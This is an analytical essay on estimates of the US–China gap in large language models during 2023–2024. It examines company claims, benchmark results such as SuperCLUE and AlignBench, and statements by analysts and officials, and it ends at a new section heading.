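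On October 24 Liu announced that the third version, Spark 3.0, had met the target. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) quoted him as saying that its overall capability was "stronger than ChatGPT". He cited the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which is affiliated with a research centre of China's cabinet. TechNode (2023) reported a narrower claim, that Spark 3.0 was better than GPT-3.5 in Chinese and comparable in English. Cao's *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* reported that Spark 3.0 had beaten GPT-3.5 in six abilities. iFlytek's shares fell by nearly 10% that day, but observers blamed reports that one of its tablets for teenagers carried an article critical of Mao Zedong, so the fall is not evidence of what investors thought of the model.

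"ChatGPT" in these claims generally meant GPT-3.5, the model on which the chatbot had launched. In October 2023, iFlytek was therefore claiming to have overtaken a product that was almost 11 months old. Its successor, GPT-4, had been out for seven months, and iFlytek aimed to match it in most areas in the first half of 2024. The testers, China Science Daily and the Guoyan Institute, were separate from the two companies but had ties to a government that wanted Chinese models to succeed.

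### Independent tests

Two groups of Chinese researchers tested the companies' models that year. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models 600 open-ended questions in Chinese, half of them follow-ups to an earlier question. They had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was better than, worse than or tied with ChatGPT's. Ernie won or tied 50% of the time and SparkDesk 49%, against 95% for GPT-4. Ernie's 50% includes ties, so ChatGPT gave the better answer at least as often as Ernie did. Both Chinese models did worse on the follow-up questions, with Ernie scoring 42% and SparkDesk 33%.

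Xu and colleagues also turned the first 300 questions into multiple-choice questions. ChatGLM2-6B, a small open-weight model from Tsinghua University, scored 58% on this version, slightly above Ernie's 57%, but only 37% on the open-ended questions. The multiple-choice format had hidden most of the difference between the two models. This is a useful check on Baidu's choice of benchmarks, because C-Eval, on which Ernie 3.5 beat GPT-4, is also multiple-choice. However, Xu and colleagues tested Ernie Bot version 2.0.4, which may not have been running the Ernie 3.5 model that Baidu advertised in June.

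*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, November 2023) tested Ernie 3.5 on 683 Chinese questions. GPT-4 marked each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer that people had checked. The table gives some of the scores. Half of the overall score comes from reasoning (mathematics and logic) and half from six language categories, two of which appear in the table.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Logic | Writing | Chinese understanding |
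|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.01 | 7.80 | 7.66 | 8.67 | 7.33 |
| GPT-4 | 7.53 | 7.56 | 7.37 | 7.93 | 6.93 |
| ChatGLM-turbo (Zhipu) | 6.24 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 7.77 | 7.17 |
| Ernie 3.5 (Baidu) | 6.14 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 7.56 | 7.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.08 | 5.68 | 5.02 | 7.03 | 5.81 |
| Spark 2 (iFlytek) | 5.74 | 4.71 | 4.74 | 7.18 | 6.97 |

These scores support Baidu's June claim fairly well. Ernie 3.5 was about level with GPT-3.5 overall and scored highest of the 17 models on Chinese understanding, which covers the country's language, culture and history. But it was far behind GPT-4 in mathematics and logic.

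The results are less favorable to iFlytek. Liu Qingfeng had claimed a lead in three areas in May. Spark 2, a later version than the one he had described, was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 in writing, level with it on open-ended questions at 7.29 each, and a full point behind in mathematics. Liu and colleagues did not test Spark 3.0, so their results neither confirm nor refute the October claim.

Their method has weaknesses too. Several of them worked at Zhipu, a rival of both companies, and Zhipu's own model came out as the best Chinese one. They also discarded the easier half of their candidate questions, using GPT-3.5, SparkDesk and a ChatGLM model to test which were easy. That removed many questions on which those three did well, but Ernie was not used in the selection, which could easily explain its lead of 0.06 over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 drafted the reference answers and marked the results, which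 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Human raters agreed with the GPT-4 judge about which of two answers was better roughly three-quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-4's lead of more than a point is probably real.

Neither group tested Ernie 4.0. Li, Jiang and Liu later tested it in their bilingual study and found that both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were better at using Chinese. Robin Li was therefore wrong, even for Chinese, to claim that Ernie 4.0 was not inferior to GPT-4 "in any respect".

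### The year's stated gaps

Robin Li also gave the smallest estimate of the year. According to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?*, he said in the spring that the gap between Ernie Bot and ChatGPT was "maybe two months at most".

In May, Jiang (2023) reported in *How quickly are China’s ChatGPT-style services catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?* that some experts thought China's industry was 18 months to three years behind ChatGPT. One expert estimated the gap at about two to three years. Jiang mentioned China's lack of access to the most advanced chips alongside these estimates, but gave no benchmark score that would explain them.

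Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023), published on November 10, gave a much shorter estimate. The headline credits "industry insiders", but the figure came from one man, Zhou Hongyi, who put the technological gap between Chinese companies and OpenAI at "one to one and half years". He said that OpenAI's trained models were more intelligent but cited no test. His company had its own model and planned to concentrate on applications, so a moderate gap in technology and a Chinese advantage in applications suited him.

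The difference between the two later estimates doesn't by itself show that China caught up by about a year between May and November, because the experts in May compared China with ChatGPT, while Zhou compared it with OpenAI, which had announced GPT-4 Turbo the week before. The May range could also mean either the lag behind ChatGPT's release, which would put a Chinese equal between May 2024 and November 2025, or the time still needed, which would put it between November 2024 and May 2026.

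Either way, it was too pessimistic for conversation in Chinese. Ernie 3.5 appeared seven months after ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues found it about level with GPT-3.5 by November. The measured lag was therefore seven to 12 months, depending on how much Baidu improved the model in between. Zhou's lower figure is close to this, but Robin Li's two months was too short, as it would have required Baidu to match ChatGPT by early summer at the latest. Baidu claimed in late June that it had, but in July Xu and colleagues reported at best a draw for its chatbot, and only if ties count as wins.

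In November, eight months after GPT-4's release, none of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested came near it, so how long they would take to catch up could not yet be measured.

### Reasons Chinese speakers gave

In February 2023, Wu Hequan, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that a model like ChatGPT needed a great deal of computing power and that only a few Chinese companies had enough. Liu Qingfeng asked for more self-reliance in computing hardware, and iFlytek worked with Huawei on a platform built on Huawei's own chips. A shortage of chips may well have slowed the Chinese response, but it can't explain why Chinese developers had not taken up training with human feedback, which OpenAI had introduced nine months before the American export controls began.

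In an article for the news site Jiemian, which Zhang translated in part, the business reporter Xiao Fang blamed Chinese internet companies for the shortage of Chinese text. She argued that they had chased quick profits for a decade, so they filled the internet with material that kills time and kept the rest on separate, closed platforms. She cited a Peking University professor's figures that 60.4% of the content on the ten million highest-ranked websites in 2021 was in English and 1.4% was in Chinese. These figures are second-hand and are based on a count of websites, not usable pages. Chinese companies could also train on English text, so the shortage is at most part of the explanation.

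Xiao's argument about commercial targets is more persuasive because it matches Ding's. She wrote that Chinese internet companies had innovated in applications and then fought one another for the same customers. Even a company that wanted to do research had to join this competition, and it assigned graduates of famous universities to keep users online longer.

Others thought China should concentrate on applications. Wu Hequan advised companies to combine AI with industries such as manufacturing and energy instead of following foreign companies into chatbots. By the end of 2023 China had more than 100 large language models, and Baidu's Robin Li called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources" a month after Baidu had released its own model (Confino, 2023). In March 2024 he told entrepreneurs that "only applications truly create direct value" (TechNode, 2024). If they had taken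 his advice, Baidu would have had fewer competitors and more potential customers for Ernie. His advice is also not evidence that Chinese companies were good at applications. Baidu's own AI models and chatbot brought in 656 million yuan in the last quarter of 2023, or 1.9% of the company's revenue.

Censorship came up mostly in the reporting of the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, whose journalists doubted that a tightly controlled internet could produce a rival to ChatGPT. Chinese ministers and founders did not complain about it publicly, but they had good reason to avoid the subject, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believed. *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China’s Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023) describes rules of April 2023 that required AI products to pass a security review and conform to official ideology. The rules clearly delayed releases. Baidu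 presented Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only in August, when the government approved a first group of services. SparkDesk launched in May and opened in September. It is harder to tell whether the rules also made the models less capable, because no one could test the same model with and without them.

### Scientists who doubted the goal

Some of China's leading AI scientists questioned whether language models were the right thing to measure. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects their statements. They were discussing general AI, a system that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

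Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said that adding parameters to existing large models could not produce general AI, because they lack causal reasoning and a cognitive architecture. He compared China's achievements with large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted to copy the structure of the brain, and was building a system of artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses, as real ones do.

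Others wanted to add to language models rather than replace them. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, thought there was still much to gain from making models larger, but that this alone would not guarantee general AI. He argued for models that act in the physical world. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expected larger models to keep improving but wanted them to take in live information from several senses.

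To check whether such remarks reflected real research, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers published since 2021 by mainly Chinese authors on language models and general AI. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and listed 24 of the rest as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. They concluded that it was "dangerously misleading" for Americans to assume that both countries were competing in the same arena.

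The list shows that the doubts were sincere, but not how common they were. Hannas and colleagues chose the 24 papers as examples and did not count how much American research raised the same problems. They acknowledge that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of Western scientists. Many of the papers also describe attempts to improve language models, for example by making fine-tuning cheaper or reducing false statements, as a developer who believed in the models would do. Zhu and Zeng, who rejected the approach more firmly, ran institutions devoted to alternatives.

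At least one government policy also treated alternatives to large models as an addition to the race with OpenAI. Beijing's city government published it in May 2023, with a section on general AI that had five items. Four dealt with large models and one with "new paths", including robots and brain-inspired systems.

The scientists' argument is still a serious challenge to treating the language-model gap as the measure of the whole contest. If general AI needs something that language models lack, China could be a year behind in language models but level or ahead in the part that decides the outcome, and a language benchmark would not show it. But Hannas and colleagues did not measure who led in brain-inspired or physical AI, so their evidence gives no reason to think that China was ahead there. Because China trailed in language models, it also had an obvious reason to hope that they were a dead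 end.

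## American estimates of the lead, 2023 to 2024

Americans who estimated their country's lead in 2023 and early 2024 usually put it at two or three years. Few explained how they had reached that figure. Others argued from test scores that China was catching up, but didn't say how long the remaining lead was. At the end of 2024, Eric Schmidt, who had given the usual estimate several times, said he had been wrong.

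### The case for a long lead

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, made the fullest argument that China was far behind. It said that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had written the April study of 26 Chinese models, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's summary presented the article as a contribution to the debate on regulation. A month earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that Chinese companies were too far behind, and too tightly regulated themselves, to take advantage.

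The article's estimate of "at least two or three years" came from conversations with Chinese AI researchers. These researchers may know about unreleased models, and they have little to gain from praising their rivals, so their opinion deserves some weight. But the article doesn't give the number of researchers, their employers or the American model they had in mind. It is also unclear whether the figure was a current lag or a forecast.

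The rest of the article supports the estimate with examples rather than measurements. Early users of Baidu's Ernie Bot found that it struggled with basic mathematics and translation. In 2022 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a long review of the field, seven months after more than 100 Stanford researchers wrote a similar one. A Google researcher found that large sections of the Beijing review came from other people's papers. Most of the Chinese models in the April study depended on Nvidia chips for training.

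Toner, Xiao and Ding also explained how censorship could make a model worse. Developers don't understand how their models work well enough to block only one topic, so their methods work "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" and may damage useful answers too. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Some users believed that XiaoIce, a chatbot from a Microsoft spin-off, had become less capable over time. A draft rule of April 2023 would have made developers verify that their training text was accurate, which is hardly possible with billions of web pages. A year later, the risk from regulation looked smaller. Triolo and Schaefer wrote in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (2024) that the regulatory upheaval had settled for the moment and that the authorities had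 approved more than 40 language models in six months.

The article's estimate of two or three years is also hard to reconcile with what Ding said elsewhere that spring. In April, he and Xiao had called the best Chinese models "not far behind", and in his June interview with Asterisk he accepted a gap of perhaps a year. Part of the difference arises because the April study did not cover GPT-4. But the interview and the article appeared in the same month, and both compared China with the best American models. The article's estimate is best read as the opinion of the researchers it relied on, since Ding and Xiao's own data do not yield it.

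The weakest step in the argument is inferring that Chinese developers were years behind because they depended on foreign ideas. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared them to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. The comparison supports their view that China was unlikely to take the lead, but not a lag of years, because a cyclist has to ride close behind to benefit from a slipstream. If published research and open-weight models make copying quick, a country could depend on foreign ideas indefinitely and still be only months behind.

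### Ding before the Senate

In September 2023 Ding testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The passage on language models in Ding (2023), *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, mostly quotes the Foreign Affairs article, so its "years, not months" repeats the June estimate. He added evidence for his distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it through an economy.

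He took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and sorted some of those indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. Research spending by a country's top three companies counted towards innovation, for example, and links between businesses and universities counted towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings, so a lower average is better.

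| Average world ranking | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but 20 places behind in diffusion. It ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding counted 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. These totals are far lower than the ones he gave Asterisk, presumably because he used a different list of conferences or years, but the American advantage is large in both sets.

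Ding told the senators that their committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times but never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption". He advised them to "keep calm and avoid overhyping" China's abilities, and said the American lead in AI should last.

This is good evidence about economic growth, Ding's main subject, but he acknowledged that it had less bearing on military power or prestige. Like the diffusion figures he gave Asterisk, it is a weak guide to who had the best language model, and most of it dates from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. He mentioned preliminary findings that Chinese companies were struggling to make language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. That gap in use could have stayed wide while the gap between the best models closed.

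### The case that China was closing in

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?* in August 2024. ITIF accepted that American models were still better but predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States or passed it. Its researchers interviewed experts, most of them anonymously, examined two Chinese start-ups and collected international statistics.

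ITIF's main evidence on language models was SuperCLUE, the Chinese-language test on which Baidu's chatbot had at best tied ChatGPT in 2023. ITIF reprinted results from two 2024 editions, and the table gives some of the scores.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | GPT-4 Turbo, 79 | GPT-4o, 81 |
| Best Chinese model | Baichuan3 and GLM-4, 73 | Qwen2-72B, 77 |
| Score gap | 6 | 4 |
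| GPT-4 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 | 64 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by three points although SuperCLUE tested the same version both times, so the June questions were probably harder. GPT-4 can serve as a fixed point for comparison. The best Chinese model went from two points below GPT-4 to four above it, while the best American model went from four above to eight above, so the American lead shrank from six points to four. China was catching up by this measure, but ITIF's claim that the gap was "quickly closing" is based on a change of two points over two months.

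The same scores also give a rough estimate of the lag. OpenAI's April version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 77 in the first edition and 75 in the second. The January version scored 79 in the first and does not appear in the second. If it had also lost two points, it would have scored 77, level with Alibaba's Qwen2. On that assumption, Alibaba matched in June a standard OpenAI had reached by January, a lag of about five months. The lag would be a little longer if the first GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, was equally good. The test was in Chinese, which helped Chinese models, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a lead of two or three years.

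ITIF's other statistics are less useful for judging who led because they are totals, and a country can produce far fewer models while its best one is nearly as good as its rival's. In 2023 American developers produced 61 notable models and Chinese developers 15. Over ten years American AI companies attracted about $605 billion in investment and Chinese companies $86 billion. China filed about four times as many AI patents as the United States in 2022, but many of China's were probably worth little, since its inventors sought protection abroad for only 4% of the patents they first filed at home, compared with 32% for American filings.

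Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the most elite AI researchers (the top 2%) who came from China rose from 10% to 26%, while the share from the United States fell from 35% to 28%. The United States still attracted more of China's best researchers than any other country did, but the share of top researchers working in China also rose, from 11% to 28%. These researchers could turn a published method into a working model, and their numbers were growing before ChatGPT appeared.

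ITIF and the Foreign Affairs article both reported that Chinese developers relied on Nvidia chips, but they disagreed about how soon that would matter. ITIF listed ways around the shortage: Chinese companies had stocks of chips, tens of thousands of resellers traded them in the Pearl River Delta, and iFlytek allegedly rented access to Nvidia's A100.

As examples of copying, Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the Beijing academy's plagiarised review, and ITIF cited Llama 3-V, a 2024 Stanford model that closely resembled one from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. Neither example is strong evidence about the two countries' best work. ModelBest's co-founder, Liu Zhiyuan, still called the gap between Chinese models and models such as GPT-4 "significant".

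Triolo and Schaefer published their survey on the National Bureau of Asian Research website in June 2024, after talking at length with Chinese AI companies, and took a position between the two sides. They wrote that some close observers believed the top fifteen Chinese companies had caught up with GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and that more might reach GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. The April SuperCLUE scores roughly support the first claim, since models from eleven Chinese companies beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and two others tied it. The second claim implies a lag of about 15 months. Triolo and Schaefer added that matching GPT-3.5 had been fairly easy, that developers could game benchmarks, and that judging models by them was "an art, not a science".

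Triolo and Schaefer expected chips to become a problem for Chinese developers later. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had stockpiled enough advanced processors for several years, and Chinese developers as a whole could train most models for the next 12 to 18 months. But American companies were assembling tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest chips, which Chinese companies largely could not do. Triolo and Schaefer thought China's best hope of remaining competitive was to build on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. On this view, China's lag could shrink in 2024 and grow again afterwards, so predictions of a long American lead and claims that China was catching up might both have been right.

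### Officials

On December 2, 2023, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a defence conference in California, "We're a couple of years ahead of China." She added that the United States would deny China its most advanced technology. Breaking Defense (2023) reported her remarks in a story about emerging technologies such as AI. Others have quoted the "couple of years" as an estimate of the lead in AI, but she may have been talking about chips. The Washington Times (2023) printed a fuller quotation, in which she had just said that America led the world in advanced semiconductor design. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023), a Bloomberg report, also described her aim as preventing China from catching up in semiconductors.

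She gave no evidence for the figure in any of these reports, and she had a reason to present the lead as real and in danger, because her department enforced the export controls and she was asking Congress for more money to do it. The South China Morning Post reported that she called Beijing "the biggest threat we've ever had" in the same speech.

Raimondo's remarks are better evidence of the controls' purpose. Triolo and Schaefer noted that in December 2023 she said explicitly, for the first time, that one purpose was to slow Chinese companies in training frontier models. Officials can adopt such a policy without an exact estimate of the lead if they believe that it exists and that they could lose it.

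Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for the controls, spoke more cautiously in July 2024. In *The China Challenge* (2024), a transcript from the Aspen Security Forum, he said that the controls were not a dam across a river and that the United States had to keep innovating. He said Huawei could make a "decent" AI chip, the Ascend 910B, but that it was not quite as good as Nvidia's A100 and was made by what he called brute force. He compared only chips and didn't estimate a gap in language models.

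### Schmidt's changing estimates

Schmidt gave more estimates than anyone else. He had chaired the congressional commission of 2021 and by 2024 chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group working on competition with China.

In October 2023 Eric Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that China was "a couple years behind". According to the Harvard Gazette (2023), he said this was because China had lost access to the best chips and its developers could not find enough Chinese text for training. He nevertheless predicted that China was "going to win". At the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in spring 2024, he raised his estimate of the American lead to "two or three years, probably", which "in my world is an eternity", Analytics India Magazine reported. In the transcript of the remark in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he also expects the lead to continue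 for a while.

He explained his optimism at the Aspen Security Forum on July 16. He said that American chips performed two to three times as well as the best China could get, and that the ratio would grow to five and then ten as Nvidia released new designs. Because models improve with scale, in unpredictable jumps, he argued that China would need an enormous amount of money to keep up. He concluded that "we're in much better shape than I expected".

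Chip speed, like the parameter counts of 2021, measures what goes into a model, so a chip that is two or three times as fast doesn't amount to a lead of two or three years. A laboratory with slower chips can use more of them, train for longer or find a more efficient method. Schmidt also said that Alibaba and ByteDance were the only Chinese companies doing significant work on large models and that the start-ups were struggling. In the June edition of SuperCLUE, however, Alibaba scored 77, the start-ups DeepSeek and Zhipu scored 76 each, and ByteDance scored 72. Schmidt may have been judging the companies by their resources rather than their models, but his list left out DeepSeek, which became famous six months later.

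By November 18 Schmidt had reversed himself. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him as saying that the United States was falling behind. He told the moderator, Graham Allison, with whom he had written the 2020 essay on Chinese AI, to add a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area" to his next book. Restricting hardware had "worked for a while", Schmidt said, but the Chinese "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". He also mentioned China's subsidies and electricity supply. The Crimson wrote of China's "newfound lead", a stronger claim than any it quoted from him.

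Schmidt was most specific in a Bloomberg interview about his new book, apparently from the same period. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said that he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and that "I'm now wrong". He thought China had caught up or was very close behind. In the previous few weeks, he said, Chinese companies had released models that rivaled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and another that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. He cited no scores, but other people could test the models he named.

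Eric Schmidt repeated the claim on television on December 15 (ABC News, *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed*, 2024). Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* quotes him as saying that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable". According to Quartz, he had thought the United States was "a couple of years ahead", but China had closed the gap despite two administrations' efforts to restrict its access to chips.

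These dates are difficult to reconcile. Six months before December was June, so by his own account China was already catching up when he reassured the audience at Aspen. To close a two-year gap in six months, Chinese developers would have had to make 30 months' worth of American progress, five times the American speed. Dozens of Chinese companies were releasing models throughout 2024, so the jump probably did not come from a single release after a long period without good ones. It is more likely that the gap had never been as long as two years, that it had not closed completely by December, or both.

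Schmidt had changed his mind similarly in 2021, when the announcement of Wu Dao 2.0 apparently persuaded him within three months that China had drawn level. Both times he moved from a comfortable American lead to near parity without giving an estimate in between. His statements show how new Chinese models impressed a well-informed American, but they are a poor measure of the gap between the countries.

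He also thought that a much smaller gap would matter. At Harvard in November he said that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would have a profound advantage because the system could do scientific research itself, and that as a result "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified".

### What the intelligence agencies published

In its annual unclassified assessment of threats to the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It described a boom in generative AI, with many new Chinese models, and called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. It added that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use large language models to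 create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks.

In this passage, ODNI does not rank Chinese language models or estimate how far behind they were. The phrase "almost certainly" applies to China's intentions, which its government had announced in its 2017 plan. The agencies considered China a leader in much the same fields that Allison and Schmidt had stressed in 2020. Two paragraphs later, ODNI did put a number on China's share of the world's capacity for making older logic chips, 39.3%, but manufacturing capacity is much easier to measure than a model's abilities.

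ODNI released the next assessment on March 18, 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), it calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a structural shift, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips now treated as the main components of national power. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) stressed continuity, with China still the primary strategic competitor. The phrase "most capable competitor" ranks China above every other rival but doesn't indicate how far it is behind the United States.

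The way agencies write these documents encourages such wording. ODNI (2026) says in its foreword that the National Intelligence Council worked with every part of the intelligence community on the text. In Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, the director said she was conveying the community's assessment. Many agencies can agree on a general phrase more easily than on a number of months, and a precise number might also reveal how they obtained it.

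### What analysts could and could not see

Outside analysts' main evidence came from research papers, released models and the chip market. Released models were the most useful. Anyone could download Qwen2 and test it without asking Alibaba, and from 2024 such models provided the strongest evidence that China was catching up. Papers showed the methods that developers were willing to describe. ITIF also reported that at least 117 generative AI products had government approval by March 2024, and cited resellers who said that the price of some Nvidia chips had doubled within a week of an American ban.

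Analysts could tell from prices that chips were scarce, but not who had them. They also could not count a company's stockpile, see how much computing it rented abroad or test a model it had not released. ITIF complained that China disclosed much less about its industry under Xi Jinping than it used to. The American government also appeared to lack full information about who was training large models on American cloud companies' computers. Triolo and Schaefer reported that in 2024 the Commerce Department was drafting a rule that would make the companies report this.

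Intelligence agencies may have filled some of these gaps, but their records are classified, so the lack of a public estimate doesn't show that they had none. Schmidt and Raimondo may have seen secret material, but neither said that their figures came from it, so this possibility doesn't make the figures more reliable.

### How companies used the Chinese threat

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies used fear of China to obtain contracts, money and lighter regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

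In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding hoped that AI companies would be easier to regulate than social media companies, because they were asking for rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The campaign against the bill suggests that at least some investors in AI companies were not asking for rules.

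Companies also proposed opposite policies in response to the same threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for tighter export controls on chips and warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity to beat China. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages over $1.5 billion.

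People with a stake in the question can still be right, and Transformer grants that some of these people had legitimate concerns. Alexandr Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, which won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, and he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, ITIF's investment figures contradict him, but he may have meant military or government budgets. In May 2023 he also said that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". A month later three researchers with no commercial interest called such fears overblown, but by the summer of 2024 SuperCLUE's results supported his view more than theirs. Wang gave no figure for the lead, however, so his accuracy can't be measured.

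Transformer's account has interests behind it too, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported CSET and the research organisation RAND under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Transformer says both organisations helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China. The article also claims that China was not racing towards general AI and cared more about spreading AI through its industries. If so, American officials misunderstood China's aims, but they could still have been right about its models, since a company that wants to sell AI to factories also has reasons to build a good model.

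Opponents of regulation could make their case even when they thought the United States was ahead. In 2026 Donald Trump told reporters, "We're leading China," and said that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Supporters of regulation argued both from a large American lead and from a small one. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that the United States had room to regulate because China was years behind and its own rules were holding it back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also concluded that the United States had room to regulate, but it thought China had largely caught up. Since China had done so under the most burdensome AI regulations in the world, it reasoned, regulation could hardly be what decides the race.

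## Chinese estimates of the gap, 2024

In the spring of 2024, Alibaba's chairman gave almost the same estimate of the American lead as Eric Schmidt, who was telling Americans that they were two or three years ahead. A few weeks earlier, a presentation to China's premier had listed reasons why the country could not match American models. Chinese test results suggested a much smaller gap, which had almost disappeared by August but widened again when OpenAI released a new model in September.

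### The briefing to Li Qiang

On March 13, 2024, Premier Li Qiang toured the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had presented Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, and saw slides on the state of Chinese AI. The slides became public when China Central Television, the state broadcaster, showed them in its report on the visit. Jiang then described them in English in the South China Morning Post article *China said to fall short of matching US advances in AI*.

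The best-known slide concerned Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on which Chinese developers had built most of their language models. The presenters called this "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". They also said that training a model of 100 billion parameters on Chinese hardware was "very unstable" because the dozens of locally developed chips came from different families, each with its own supporting technology. Training at that size spreads one calculation over many chips that have to stay synchronized, so mismatched chips are a serious handicap. A third problem was that Chinese models had to be factually accurate while also taking ideology into account.

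"Built on Llama" can mean two things. A developer can download Meta's trained parameters and train them further on Chinese text, in which case much of the model's ability comes from Meta. The developer can also copy Llama's published design and train a new model from scratch, which takes far more computing power and skill. The passages that the South China Morning Post quoted don't distinguish between the two. In both cases the developer depends on Meta, but that dependence doesn't show how far behind the model is.

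Those passages also contain no benchmark score and no estimate of the gap in months or years. Journalists turned a complaint about dependence into an estimate of distance. The South China Morning Post wrote that China was "falling short" of matching the United States, and a picture caption mentioned a "widening gap". Two days after the visit, *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) repeated the story for American readers. *China worries about falling behind on AI* (Nover) described the country as "falling far behind", though nothing in the quoted slides supports the word "far".

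Mendoza and Nover both attributed the warning to researchers at the academy, but the broadcaster had not named an author. The slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that worked closely with the academy. Zhipu confirmed to the South China Morning Post that it had been present and said it had already built a model of about 100 billion parameters itself. If Zhipu wrote the slides, it was making its own model look more valuable by telling the premier that most of its competitors relied on an American company. The complaint about chips also reads partly as a request for help. The presenters had good reason to stress China's weaknesses to a man who could respond with funding, but those weaknesses could still have been real.

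The South China Morning Post called the academy a private non-profit organisation, founded in 2018, but the science ministry and Beijing's city government had backed it. "Private" may describe its legal form, but it understates how close the academy was to the state. State television showed the slides in its report when it could have left them out, so the government apparently did not mind the public seeing them.

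Around the same time, Li told developers in Beijing that the government would increase its support and create a more relaxed environment for the industry. Mendoza reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, saw a change of emphasis from control to development. He thought the weak economy and a fear of falling behind the United States had caused it. At the time, nobody had told the public how large the gap was.

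### Joe Tsai's two years

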